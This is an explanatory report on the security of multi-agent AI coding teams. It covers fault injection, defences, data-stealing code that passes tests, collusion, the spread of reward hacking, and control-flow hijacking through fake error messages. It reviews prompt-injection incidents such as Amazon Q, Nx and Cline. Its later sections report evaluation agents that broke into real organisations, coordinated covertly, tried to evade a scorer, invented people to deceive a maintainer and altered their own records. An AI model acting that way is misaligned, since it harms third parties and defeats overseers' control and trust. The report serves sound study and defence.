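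Adding a second engineer to MetaGPT or removing a debater from MAD would do more to settle the matter, but Huang and colleagues did neither. For now, a company that wants protection from one bad coder has better reason to add a second coder to solve the same problem than to add a manager. The protection is limited, though, because two agents on the same model may make the same mistake.

### Which errors get through

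Teams usually handle errors that stop a program from running better than errors that change its answer. Across the six systems, the average score on code fell from 65 to 48 with syntactic errors and to 39 with semantic ones. The contrast was clearest in Self-collaboration, which uses a compiler to check that the code runs. Syntactic errors barely affected its score (76.2 to 75.6), while semantic errors cut it to 40.9. SPP and AgentVerse were exceptions, scoring about six points lower with syntactic errors than with semantic ones.

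Glaring mistakes can also do less harm than modest ones. With one message in five altered, raising the share of bad lines from 20% to 40% lowered the average score from 61 to 53, but raising it to 60% made no further difference. Huang and colleagues attribute this to teammates noticing very bad code and sending it back. Spreading the errors over more messages did more harm. With three messages in five altered, and only 20% of the lines wrong in each, the average fell to 48.

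Injected errors sometimes improved results. MAD solved 67% of the programming problems with syntactic errors injected and 62% without. Huang and colleagues examined a Camel conversation in which a teammate pointed out an injected bug, and the programmer fixed it together with an older bug that nobody had mentioned. They also suggest that debaters running on the same model can get stuck repeating themselves, and that an obvious mistake gets them unstuck.

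Comments, the notes programmers write in code for human readers, are a weak point. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the agents noticed a bug when the code had no comments. After someone added a comment that the bug had been corrected, the agents in all six systems accepted the same faulty code.

The faulty agent's position may matter as well. MetaGPT solved 26.8% of the programming problems with a sabotaged Engineer and 22.0% with a sabotaged Product Manager. Camel also did worse when the sabotaged agent was the one giving instructions (25.3%) rather than the one following them (29.3%). These gaps are only suggestive, because they amount to about eight problems in MetaGPT and six or seven in Camel.

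Wang and colleagues found the reverse in MetaGPT, where attacks on the design phase did the least damage. Both results may be right, because a secret function can get lost between the Product Manager and the code, while an honest Engineer will implement a wrong requirement as part of its job.

### Telling the others to be suspicious

Huang and colleagues tried two defences. The Challenger is an instruction added to every agent's profile. Before starting its own work, the agent must judge whether the message it received contains deliberate errors. The Inspector is an additional agent that reads every message and rewrites the ones it considers faulty.

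They tested both on the programming problems, using Self-collaboration and Camel. Self-collaboration's scores were:

| Defence | No faulty agent | Faulty agent (AutoTransform) | Faulty agent (AutoInject) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

With AutoTransform, the faulty agent lowered the team's performance by 32.9 points, and the two defences together recovered 31.7 of them. The paper's headline claim that the defences recover up to 96.4% of the loss comes from this result. With AutoInject, they recovered 93%.

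These are large gains, and the defences did almost no harm when every agent was honest. But the test favoured the defences. The Challenger's text for each agent states as fact that a malicious colleague is on the team, which was true in the sabotaged runs. The programs were also short single functions, which an agent can check line by line.

The defences did much worse on larger programs. Lee and colleagues gave the Challenger and Inspector the same web and graphical tasks, again with GPT-4.1-mini. Without an attack, the team completed 68% of the graphical tasks and 45% of the web tasks. When a malicious agent altered role profiles, task instructions or outputs, the team completed only 4% to 15%. The defences identified fewer than half of the affected agents.

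Identifying the affected agents didn't always enable the team to complete its tasks. When Lee and colleagues damaged outputs at random on the graphical tasks, the defences identified 86% of the affected agents, but the team completed only 47% of the tasks. The checks also cost about three times as much as the agents' own work.

Lee and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own, which gives them a reason to favour it. In their system, agents check the work of selected other agents against the requirements of their roles. If an agent keeps failing, a separate agent replaces it with a new one with a revised profile. The system completed between 44% and 64% of the tasks under the same attacks. An independent comparison would be more convincing, but Huang and colleagues' 96.4% is not a safe estimate for larger projects.

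### Code that passes every test

A team can deliver a perfect score and malware at the same time. Bowers and colleagues tried their data-stealing function on a coder alone, a coder with a tester, and a coder with a reviewer and a tester, using the 164 HumanEval problems. The results with GPT-4.1-mini, averaged over three runs, were:

| Team | Function survives, inserted once | Function survives, reinserted after each revision | Problems solved, no attack | Model calls, no attack | Model calls, repeated attack |
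|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 100% | 100% | 94.7% | 164 | 164 |
| Coder and tester | 92.48% | 100% | 95.9% | 347 | 350 |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | 1.42% | 6.71% | 95.3% | 529 | 1,153 |

The tester was little use because the malicious function doesn't change the answers that the tests compare. In Bowers and colleagues' runs, the share of problems solved was about 95% with or without the function. To catch it, somebody would have to test for things the program shouldn't do, such as contacting an unknown address.

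The malware was more likely to survive when the coder wrote good code. If the program passes its tests the first time, the coder has no reason to change it, and the inserted function stays. With Mistral 7B and Code Llama 7B, which solved fewer than a third of the problems, a function inserted once survived the tester in only about a quarter of cases, probably because the code kept failing its tests and the coder accidentally dropped the function when rewriting the program.

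The 100% for repeated insertion with a tester follows from the experiment's design, because the attacker puts the function back after every revision and the tester cannot block the program's release. A reviewer can block it, and with one on the team, the function survived the repeated attack on only about 11 of the 164 problems.

In the other 153 or so cases, the reviewer was still refusing the code when the rounds ran out. Bowers and colleagues count this as a failed attack, which is reasonable if a refusal blocks the release. But the function was still in the code, so the customer would have no usable calculator until somebody excluded the attacker.

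The inserted function was also incomplete. The code printed in the paper defines it but never calls it, so it wouldn't have stolen anything. Wang and colleagues' judge would have graded such a program as containing malicious code that doesn't work. Bowers and colleagues added the missing call only in later tests.

When nobody attacked it, the team with a reviewer made about 3.2 model calls per problem, compared with 2.1 for the coder and tester and one for the coder alone, but it solved no more problems. Under the repeated attack, it made seven calls per problem because the reviewer kept sending the code back. A company could treat a sudden rise like this as a warning sign, although Bowers and colleagues didn't test that.

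Adding a dedicated security agent to the coder and tester required one more call per problem, and the agent caught every plain insertion. But misleading comments in the code raised the attack's success rate from 0% to as much as 71.95%.

### More than one bad agent

A second faulty agent usually lowers performance further, by an amount that depends on its role. Huang and colleagues tested pairs of faulty agents in AgentVerse on the arithmetic questions. With AutoInject, a faulty solver alone lowered the score from 28% to 20%. Adding a faulty critic lowered it to 14%, and adding a faulty planner instead lowered it to 12%. With AutoTransform, a faulty solver and planner together lowered the score to 2%, or one correct answer out of 50.

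These agents made their mistakes independently. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of collusion, in which two agents had instructions to pursue a harmful goal together. The attack succeeded only if both carried out their part. The agents worked in teams of four on tasks in education, law, finance, healthcare and news, none of which involved software. The study used ten models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

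With GPT-4o, the joint attack succeeded in only 2% to 6% of cases across three ways of organising the team, but at least one of the two agents carried out its part in 14% to 48% of cases. The low success rate therefore reflects the agents' difficulty in coordinating more than the team's ability to stop them. If one agent's part is to leak a customer's records, the customer is harmed nearly as much even if the other agent fails.

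The numbers are rough. Each combination of attack, model and team had only 50 cases, and two of the results for one small Llama model are inconsistent. Kavathekar and colleagues report that both agents succeeded in 34% of cases, but that at least one succeeded in 20%.

A single malicious agent appeared more dangerous than several working together. With GPT-4o, one agent that gave false or useless answers misled the team or made the task fail in 28% to 48% of cases. The comparison is uneven, though, because either outcome is easier to achieve than a joint plan. Two agents that deliberately contradicted each other succeeded in 8% to 20% of cases. An agent that only tried to persuade its colleagues to do something harmful never succeeded, with any model or team.

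Agents may be swayed more by a bad example than by a bad argument. Hu and colleagues trained small open models by rewarding them for passing tests, until the models learned to cheat. They then showed clean agents solutions that a cheating model had written for other problems. After seeing ten solutions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its own submissions, and one on Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%. The figure was 17% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could try again, it cheated in about a quarter of cases.

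The habit also spread through written plans, and in some teams it continued after the original cheat had left. Hu and colleagues worked out when this should happen. Let $x_t$ be the share of cheating solutions among those that pass the tests at step $t$, and suppose each new agent sees $k$ of them. If cheating is still rare, the chance that one of the $k$ solutions is a cheat is about $k x_t$. Let $\theta$ be the probability that an agent cheats after seeing one such example, and $u_0$ the probability that it passes when it has seen none. Cheating solutions then make up about $k x_t \theta / u_0$ of the next set, so

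$x_{t+1} \approx R x_t$, where $R = k\theta / u_0$.

Cheating dies out if $R$ is below 1 and spreads if it is above 1. Suppose that each agent sees five solutions and has a 10% chance of copying a cheat. If agents can solve 80% of the problems honestly, $R$ is about 0.6 and cheating fades. If harder problems cut that to 40%, $R$ is 1.25 and cheating spreads, because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheating ones. Hu and colleagues saw this kind of growth with Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems. As the code passed from agent to agent, it also picked up more persuasive comments justifying the cheat.

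*A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) applies a similar rule to code repositories that many agents modify. A fault keeps spreading once each faulty change passes it to more than one other change on average.

Checking code before release reduced cheating in Hu and colleagues' agent teams. Every model they tested cheated less when it had to review its own work, and separate agents that could reject code blocked most of the cheating. The strictest of these agents also rejected some honest solutions, and most became more lenient when they could see that the code had passed its tests.

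## Outside content that takes control of the pipeline

An attacker can take over a team of agents by controlling something the agents read, even without supplying any of the agents or writing the user's request. The BMI calculator's Product Manager looks up web pages, and the Engineer may read the documentation of the packages it uses. Once the calculator is public, another agent may sort bug reports that anyone can file. Any of these texts can contain instructions from an attacker.

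### Why agents follow instructions they find

In a prompt injection, the hidden instructions reach the model as text, just as the role profile and the user's request do. Triedman and colleagues argue that models cannot tell harmless input from malicious input. A sentence on a web page can therefore have the same effect as an order from the user.

The user is the victim of a prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to produce something it should refuse.

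Coding agents read a lot of text that outsiders can write. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes hidden instructions in Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for managing software projects, that can make agents access sensitive data with a developer's permissions. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports that Mozilla's 0DIN demonstrated how a code repository that looked clean could expose users of the coding agent Claude Code to a remote takeover. In *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a security bulletin on two of its coding tools, AWS acknowledges that their agents could open a malicious file with simple search commands without asking the developer first. Invisible characters sometimes disguised the commands.

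### A false error message

Triedman and colleagues' attack, control-flow hijacking, targets the status reports that determine which agent acts next. In their simplest example, a user asks a team of agents to show the contents of a file. The orchestrator passes the request to the file agent, which opens the file and finds a fake error message. According to the message, the user lacks permission to view the file and must run it as a program to get access. The file agent returns the message as its result. Since the orchestrator's job includes working around errors, it gives the file to an agent that can run code, and that agent runs the attacker's program.

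The paper describes a run as a sequence of actions. If $A_i^{\alpha}$ stands for agent $i$ carrying out action $\alpha$, and $d'$ is the attacker's document, a hijacked run looks like this:

$A_1^{\alpha} \to \dots \to A_n^{\sigma(d')} \to \text{attack trace}$

The run is normal until an agent reads $d'$. After that, the agents carry out the actions the attacker chose.

This is an example of the confused-deputy problem, which Norm Hardy described in 1988. An attacker tricks a program, the deputy, into using permissions that the attacker lacks. Here, the attacker cannot give orders to the code-running agent, but the orchestrator can. The false message reaches the orchestrator as a report from its own file agent, and nothing marks it as an outsider's request.

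### How often it worked

Triedman and colleagues tested the attack on five orchestration arrangements from three open-source systems. Three were from Microsoft's AutoGen. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator picks the next agent and keeps a written record of the task. Selector works similarly but without the record, and Round Robin calls the agents in a preset order. The other two were CrewAI's default orchestrator and MetaGPT's Data Interpreter, which writes and runs code in a notebook. The Data Interpreter is a different arrangement from MetaGPT's simulated software company, so the results don't show how that company's Product Manager and Engineer would respond to the attack.

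In the main test, the user asked the team of agents to look at a web page. The page led the agents to download a second file, and trying to open that file set off the attack. The attacker's program was an undisguised reverse shell, which gives the attacker remote control of the computer. The experimenters changed the code-running agent so that it recorded any attempt to run the program instead of running it. They tested each combination of three versions of the error message and two wordings of the user's request ten times, so each figure below is based on about 60 trials.

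| Arrangement | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper gives averages across models of 45% to 64%, but these look too low. The figures in the table average 67%, 70% and 77% for the three AutoGen arrangements, and the paper prints those same averages for a different test, in which the malicious file was already on the user's computer. The two sets of averages are probably swapped. If so, the web attack succeeded in about 49% to 77% of attempts, depending on the arrangement.

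The attack's success also depended on how it was delivered. When the false message and the program were on the same web page, average success rates against AutoGen fell to between 19% and 22%. A screenshot of the page, with no machine-readable text, still worked in 27% to 36% of attempts. A malicious local file almost never worked against MetaGPT (3%), although the web version often did.

Running the agents in an isolated environment doesn't protect the data inside it. Triedman and colleagues used the same method on CrewAI to make agents collect a user's personal information and send it away, and succeeded in 3% to 65% of attempts. The attack worked more often with GPT-4o as the orchestrator than with GPT-4o-mini, probably because the larger model was better at completing multi-step tasks.

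Three older prompt-injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of attempts in the setups the researchers tested. Triedman and colleagues conclude that control-flow hijacking is a separate kind of attack. But it also consists of instructions in a document that agents then follow, so by the usual definition it is a prompt injection, though a better disguised one. Three templates are too few to show that teams of agents resist other prompt injections.

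### Why one agent's refusal wasn't enough

A model's refusals of direct requests to run malicious code did not reliably predict the safety of a team built on it. GPT-4o refused 72% of these requests and never ran the code, but GPT-4o teams ran it in 58% to 90% of attempts when the attack came from the malicious web page. Gemini 1.5 Flash never refused a direct request and carried out 41% of them, but AutoGen teams using it ran the code in at most 20% of attempts in the test with a malicious local file.

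In the recorded conversations, the systems got around refusals in several ways. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file agent then wrote a reverse shell, with a comment warning people not to run it, and the code-running agent ran it. A refusal stops only that agent's step, and the orchestrator can treat it like any other failure and try another agent.

In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the malicious program and wrote warnings into the code, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator acted on that report and ordered the agent to run the program.

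A cautious orchestrator didn't always prevent the attack either. One CrewAI orchestrator flagged the file as possibly unsafe to run and decided to find a safe way to read it. It tested its approach on a dummy file, recognized that this wasn't the file the user wanted, then returned to the original and ran the attacker's program. An AutoGen team finished its task, then explored the folder, found a malicious file the user had never mentioned, and ran it.

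All four models date from 2024. The evidence on later ones comes mostly from attacks on single coding agents.

### How an instruction spreads from agent to agent

A malicious instruction can also pass from one agent to the next, much as a computer worm passes between machines. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, using a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents, including a manager and a robot engineer. After the agents had started a harmless research task, the researchers sent one of them an order designed to cause an explosion. They never sent it to the manager, which had authority over the others, or to the robot engineer, which would probably have obeyed without passing it on.

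The agents mostly spread the order in their own words. In one run, an agent described it to a colleague as an urgent job for an industrial customer. The colleague told the manager that she had suspended the normal project. The manager then told the robot engineer to prepare the mixture and to follow the safety procedures "as confirmed with" the first agent. After three messages, a stranger's order had become a routine instruction from the manager. This is the confused-deputy problem repeated at every step. A filter that looks for copies of the original text would miss such a message.

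Malicious text can also include an instruction to reproduce itself, as in Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024), which Triedman and colleagues cite. With GPT-4o, this text led teams of agents to take harmful actions over 80% of the time.

Without a defence, 23% of Peigné and colleagues' simulations ended in an explosion, including half of those with GPT-4o-mini. The researchers tried two kinds of defence: a general warning in each agent's instructions, and a "vaccine", which was a false memory of having received a malicious order and handled it safely. Each had a passive version, in which the agent was only supposed to be wary or refuse, and an active version, in which it was also supposed to work to stop the order from spreading.

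To measure the cost, they gave agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many they accepted. The averages across five models from OpenAI were:

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Unusual harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

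The warnings made agents much less cooperative. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had no explosions in 36 simulations with either warning, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 92% to 26% with the passive warning and 17% with the active one. The vaccines gave similar protection on average without measurably reducing cooperation, so making agents safer doesn't necessarily make them less cooperative.

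The averages also don't show failures on individual models. Both warnings made GPT-3.5 less safe, and the passive vaccine did not make GPT-4o-mini any safer. Each average covers 180 simulations, and the active vaccine led the passive warning by only five, too few to tell which works better.

A similar warning, Huang and colleagues' Challenger, barely lowered the scores of an honest programming team. Both results can be right, because a team solving short coding problems rarely has to accept an odd request. Peigné and colleagues say that software teams may behave differently from the agents in their laboratory, and that accepting unusual requests is only a rough measure of cooperation.

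### Amazon Q: an order to delete everything

In July 2025, an attacker planted instructions in the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant from Amazon Web Services. The instructions were to delete the user's local files and cloud resources, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025).

The attacker got in through an ordinary security mistake. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that builds the extension held an access token with overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and an automatic process included it in version 1.84.0.

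The extension had been installed more than 964,000 times since its launch, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). That figure is not the number of people who received the bad version. AWS found that a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running, so the users who got it were protected more by luck than by any safeguard. The company revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

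The attack shows that a trusted update can deliver a malicious prompt as easily as malicious code. It involved only one AI agent, which didn't have to find the instruction on a web page or in a project file.

### Nx: malware that used the victims' own agents

A month later, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a set of tools for building software. Strumpflohner describes the break-in in *S1ngularity*. The attackers proposed a change to the project and put commands in the proposal's title. An automatic check meant to validate the title ran the commands. This gave the attackers access to the repository and then to the token for publishing on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The break-in involved no AI agent.

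The malicious versions of Nx, which has about six million installations a week, were available for four hours on 26 August 2025. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found that more than 1,700 users had secrets such as passwords and access tokens leaked publicly. In a second wave, the attackers used stolen tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public.

Once the malware was on a victim's computer, it searched for three AI coding tools (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q) and prompted any it found to look for sensitive files. The instruction came directly from a program on the user's machine, as if the user had typed it, so the attack was closer to impersonating the user than to hiding an instruction in a document.

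The AI part of the attack worked badly. About half of the victims in Wiz's data had at least one of the AI tools, and the tools succeeded in under a quarter of cases. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and a version of the instruction that presented the search as authorised security testing drew more refusals. In many other cases, the tools searched only the Nx folder and leaked worthless files. The tools exposed fewer than 100 valid secrets in some 20,000 files, while the attack as a whole leaked over 2,000, most of them through the malware's ordinary code.

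About 15% of victims had two or more of the tools, but the tools didn't work together. Nx addressed the break-in by ending its use of long-lived publishing tokens, requiring a person to approve each release, and blocking automatic checks on outsiders' proposals until someone approves them.

### Cline: a bug report as a way in

The attack on Cline, an open-source coding tool, is the closest of the three to the mechanism in Triedman and colleagues' experiments. In December 2025, Cline set up an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 to sort the issues that users post on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, explains that anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue and that the agent could run commands on the machine where it worked. Each issue's title went directly into the agent's instructions.

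In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan tested the weakness on a copy of the repository. The agent carried out the planted instruction in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. The title he used in the test imitated a tool's error message, so a false status report also worked on a single agent running a much newer model than those Triedman and colleagues used.

The sorting agent had few permissions and couldn't change Cline's code. But it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the process that published Cline's nightly versions. An attacker who ran commands through the agent could put altered files in the cache, and the publishing process would then load them while it had access to Cline's publishing credentials. That process didn't use a language model, but it accepted files from its own project's cache much as the orchestrator accepted a report from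 its own file agent.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no answer despite several attempts. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes after he went public on 9 February. But Cline deleted the wrong npm token while replacing its credentials, and on 17 February somebody used the token that was still active to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

That version installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' computers without asking. The rest of the program was unchanged, according to GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). The version was available for about eight hours and had about 4,000 downloads, a figure that LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes from the blog grith.ai. Rizwan stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that nobody received malicious code. But whoever held the token could have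 published something much worse.

It is less certain that the thief got the token through the sorting agent. The grith.ai blog presents this as fact, while Rizwan's account explains what an attacker could have done. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache in late January and early February. He called the agent the most obvious entry point but said he couldn't be sure.

Two agents were involved, one that sorted issues and one that arrived on users' computers, but they never exchanged work. Cline has since replaced its long-lived npm tokens and stopped using the cache in any process that handles publishing credentials. It says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands. Other developers have also tried such permission limits.

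### Later attacks through extensions, plugins and instruction files

Attackers have continued to target coding agents in 2026, though not always with prompt injection. On 29 October, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours to users of the code editor Cursor. It opened a back door into their computers and affected up to 5,000 people, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, whether or not an agent read anything. Help Net Security says researchers found the file on Open VSX, a public extension marketplace, while *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) places it in Cursor's own marketplace.

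In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed a flaw that let an attacker replace a plugin's code even after a developer had reviewed the plugin and pinned its version. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all had the flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents, Microsoft had not yet done so, and Google retired Gemini CLI without a fix. AIR had demonstrated the attack but did not report that criminals had used it.

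An October 2026 case was a prompt injection in the strict sense. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes how the security company Forever Security found a planted instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder. Developers use such files to give coding agents standing instructions for a project. This one looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but was meant to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped it on the customer's computer, and nobody knows how the file got there.

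In Forever's tests, Codex installed the package or a harmless substitute in more than 90% of attempts. The researchers then wrote a different file for Claude Code, and in about half of attempts Claude Code sent the user's login token to a server they controlled. The two attacks differ too much for a fair comparison of the products, and Forever has a financial interest in the results because it sells protection against such attacks. Still, the results are evidence that prompt injection remains a problem for models newer than those of 2024.

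In the Claude Code test, the file also tried to make Claude Code start a helper agent whose requests would go through the researchers' server from the beginning. In about a fifth of tests, this let the researchers run code on the computer in the same session.

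## Agents that cause harm without an attacker

An agent can break into somebody's computer even when no outsider has planted an instruction and nobody has altered its role profile. This happens when the permitted ways of doing its task fail and it tries one that nobody permitted. An Engineer agent that deletes a failing test for the BMI calculator is a mild case. Much more serious cases occurred in the summer of 2026, involving agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models.

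A compromised agent serves the attacker's aim, and a security team can look for the altered profile or message and remove it. In these cases, the agents pursued an aim set by the people who ran them but chose harmful means to reach it, so there was no altered profile or message to remove.

The best-documented cases come from cybersecurity evaluations, in which an agent must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Testers usually switch off the cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and actions) to see what the model can do without them.

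### Hugging Face: an attack over a check that didn't exist

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a program. The instructions ruled out any other route. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited that way, so many agents had an impossible task.

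OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that a scorer would review the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of them spent days trying to get around this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

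The Decoder had reported that the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

The agents organised themselves into something like a software team, with roles that no person had assigned. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received work that originated with this agent. Agents acting as recruiters persuaded others that had little budget left to try experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would teach the group something.

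According to METR, most agents that joined the attack had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they joined anyway because it might help the group. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they readily accepted assignments. In Peigné and colleagues' simulated laboratory, agents also passed on a harmful order as if it were routine work, but an attacker had supplied that order.

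The agents obtained credentials, private database records and private code from Hugging Face. A large share of the runs stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The agents had not found a general way to cheat. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its cyber classifiers.

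METR's detailed account is less certain than it appears. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part. These reading agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and METR could not rule out that the reading agents had lied.

### Three companies that weren't part of the exercise

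After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular. The models had received their normal safety training but ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring.

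Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the six runs. The fictional company it was assigned to attack shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real company. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop for that reason.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the computers'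 clocks gave the year as 2026.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it identified the company as unrelated to the exercise.

Only the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic presents this as a reason for cautious optimism, but the models had different tasks and saw different evidence, so the comparison can't show that newer models behave better. In a later assessment, Anthropic counted four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same partner. It also had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan, and found no other case as severe.

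### A maintainer who refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in the same month. It was testing seven models on simulated networks and had given them internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber classifiers were off. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent rather than separate attacks.

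In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it believes that only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

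Agents also cooperated across runs. One posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI.

Some of the prompts contained a mistake that led agents to conclude the task had no solution within the rules. AISI thinks this contributed to their behavior, but some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task. OpenAI also notes that the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet.

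### A newer model in a simulation

AISI next tested whether OpenAI's models would attempt such attacks in a simulation with no access to live systems. With its cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs, without being asked to. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also created false identities and used them to argue against accurate security reviews.

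Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

Unlike the two older models, Astra often asked for permission first. It got an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A software pipeline that runs overnight could have the same problem if permission requests go only to an orchestrator whose job is to keep the work moving.

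OpenAI's own results are much more favourable to Astra. OpenAI says Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does. In one of OpenAI's tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket that contrasts OpenAI's claims with the independent findings.

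Both sets of results can be right, because Astra may respect boundaries more often in the situations OpenAI tested but less often in the one AISI built. AISI's 29.2% counts completed attacks, so it partly measures skill, as did the malware success rates in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole result, because AISI found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often. The main uncertainty is whether Astra noticed that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

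### Did the agents mean any harm?

A malicious agent works towards a harmful end, and nobody has shown that any of these agents did. METR interprets their actions as attempts to pass a test. Anthropic saw no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own, and AISI describes the deception of the maintainer as a by-product of solving the task. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want.

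Harm can be deliberate even when it is only a means to another goal. A burglar who breaks a window to reach a safe breaks it on purpose, even if he doesn't care about the window. Similarly, when an agent invents people to deceive a maintainer and then cleans up the evidence when challenged, the harm is hard to describe as accidental. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real.

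The main argument against inferring intent is that some agents were mistaken about what they were doing. Anthropic had told its models that their environment was simulated and had given them the task of attacking something. AISI could not be certain when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and describes the evidence as mixed.

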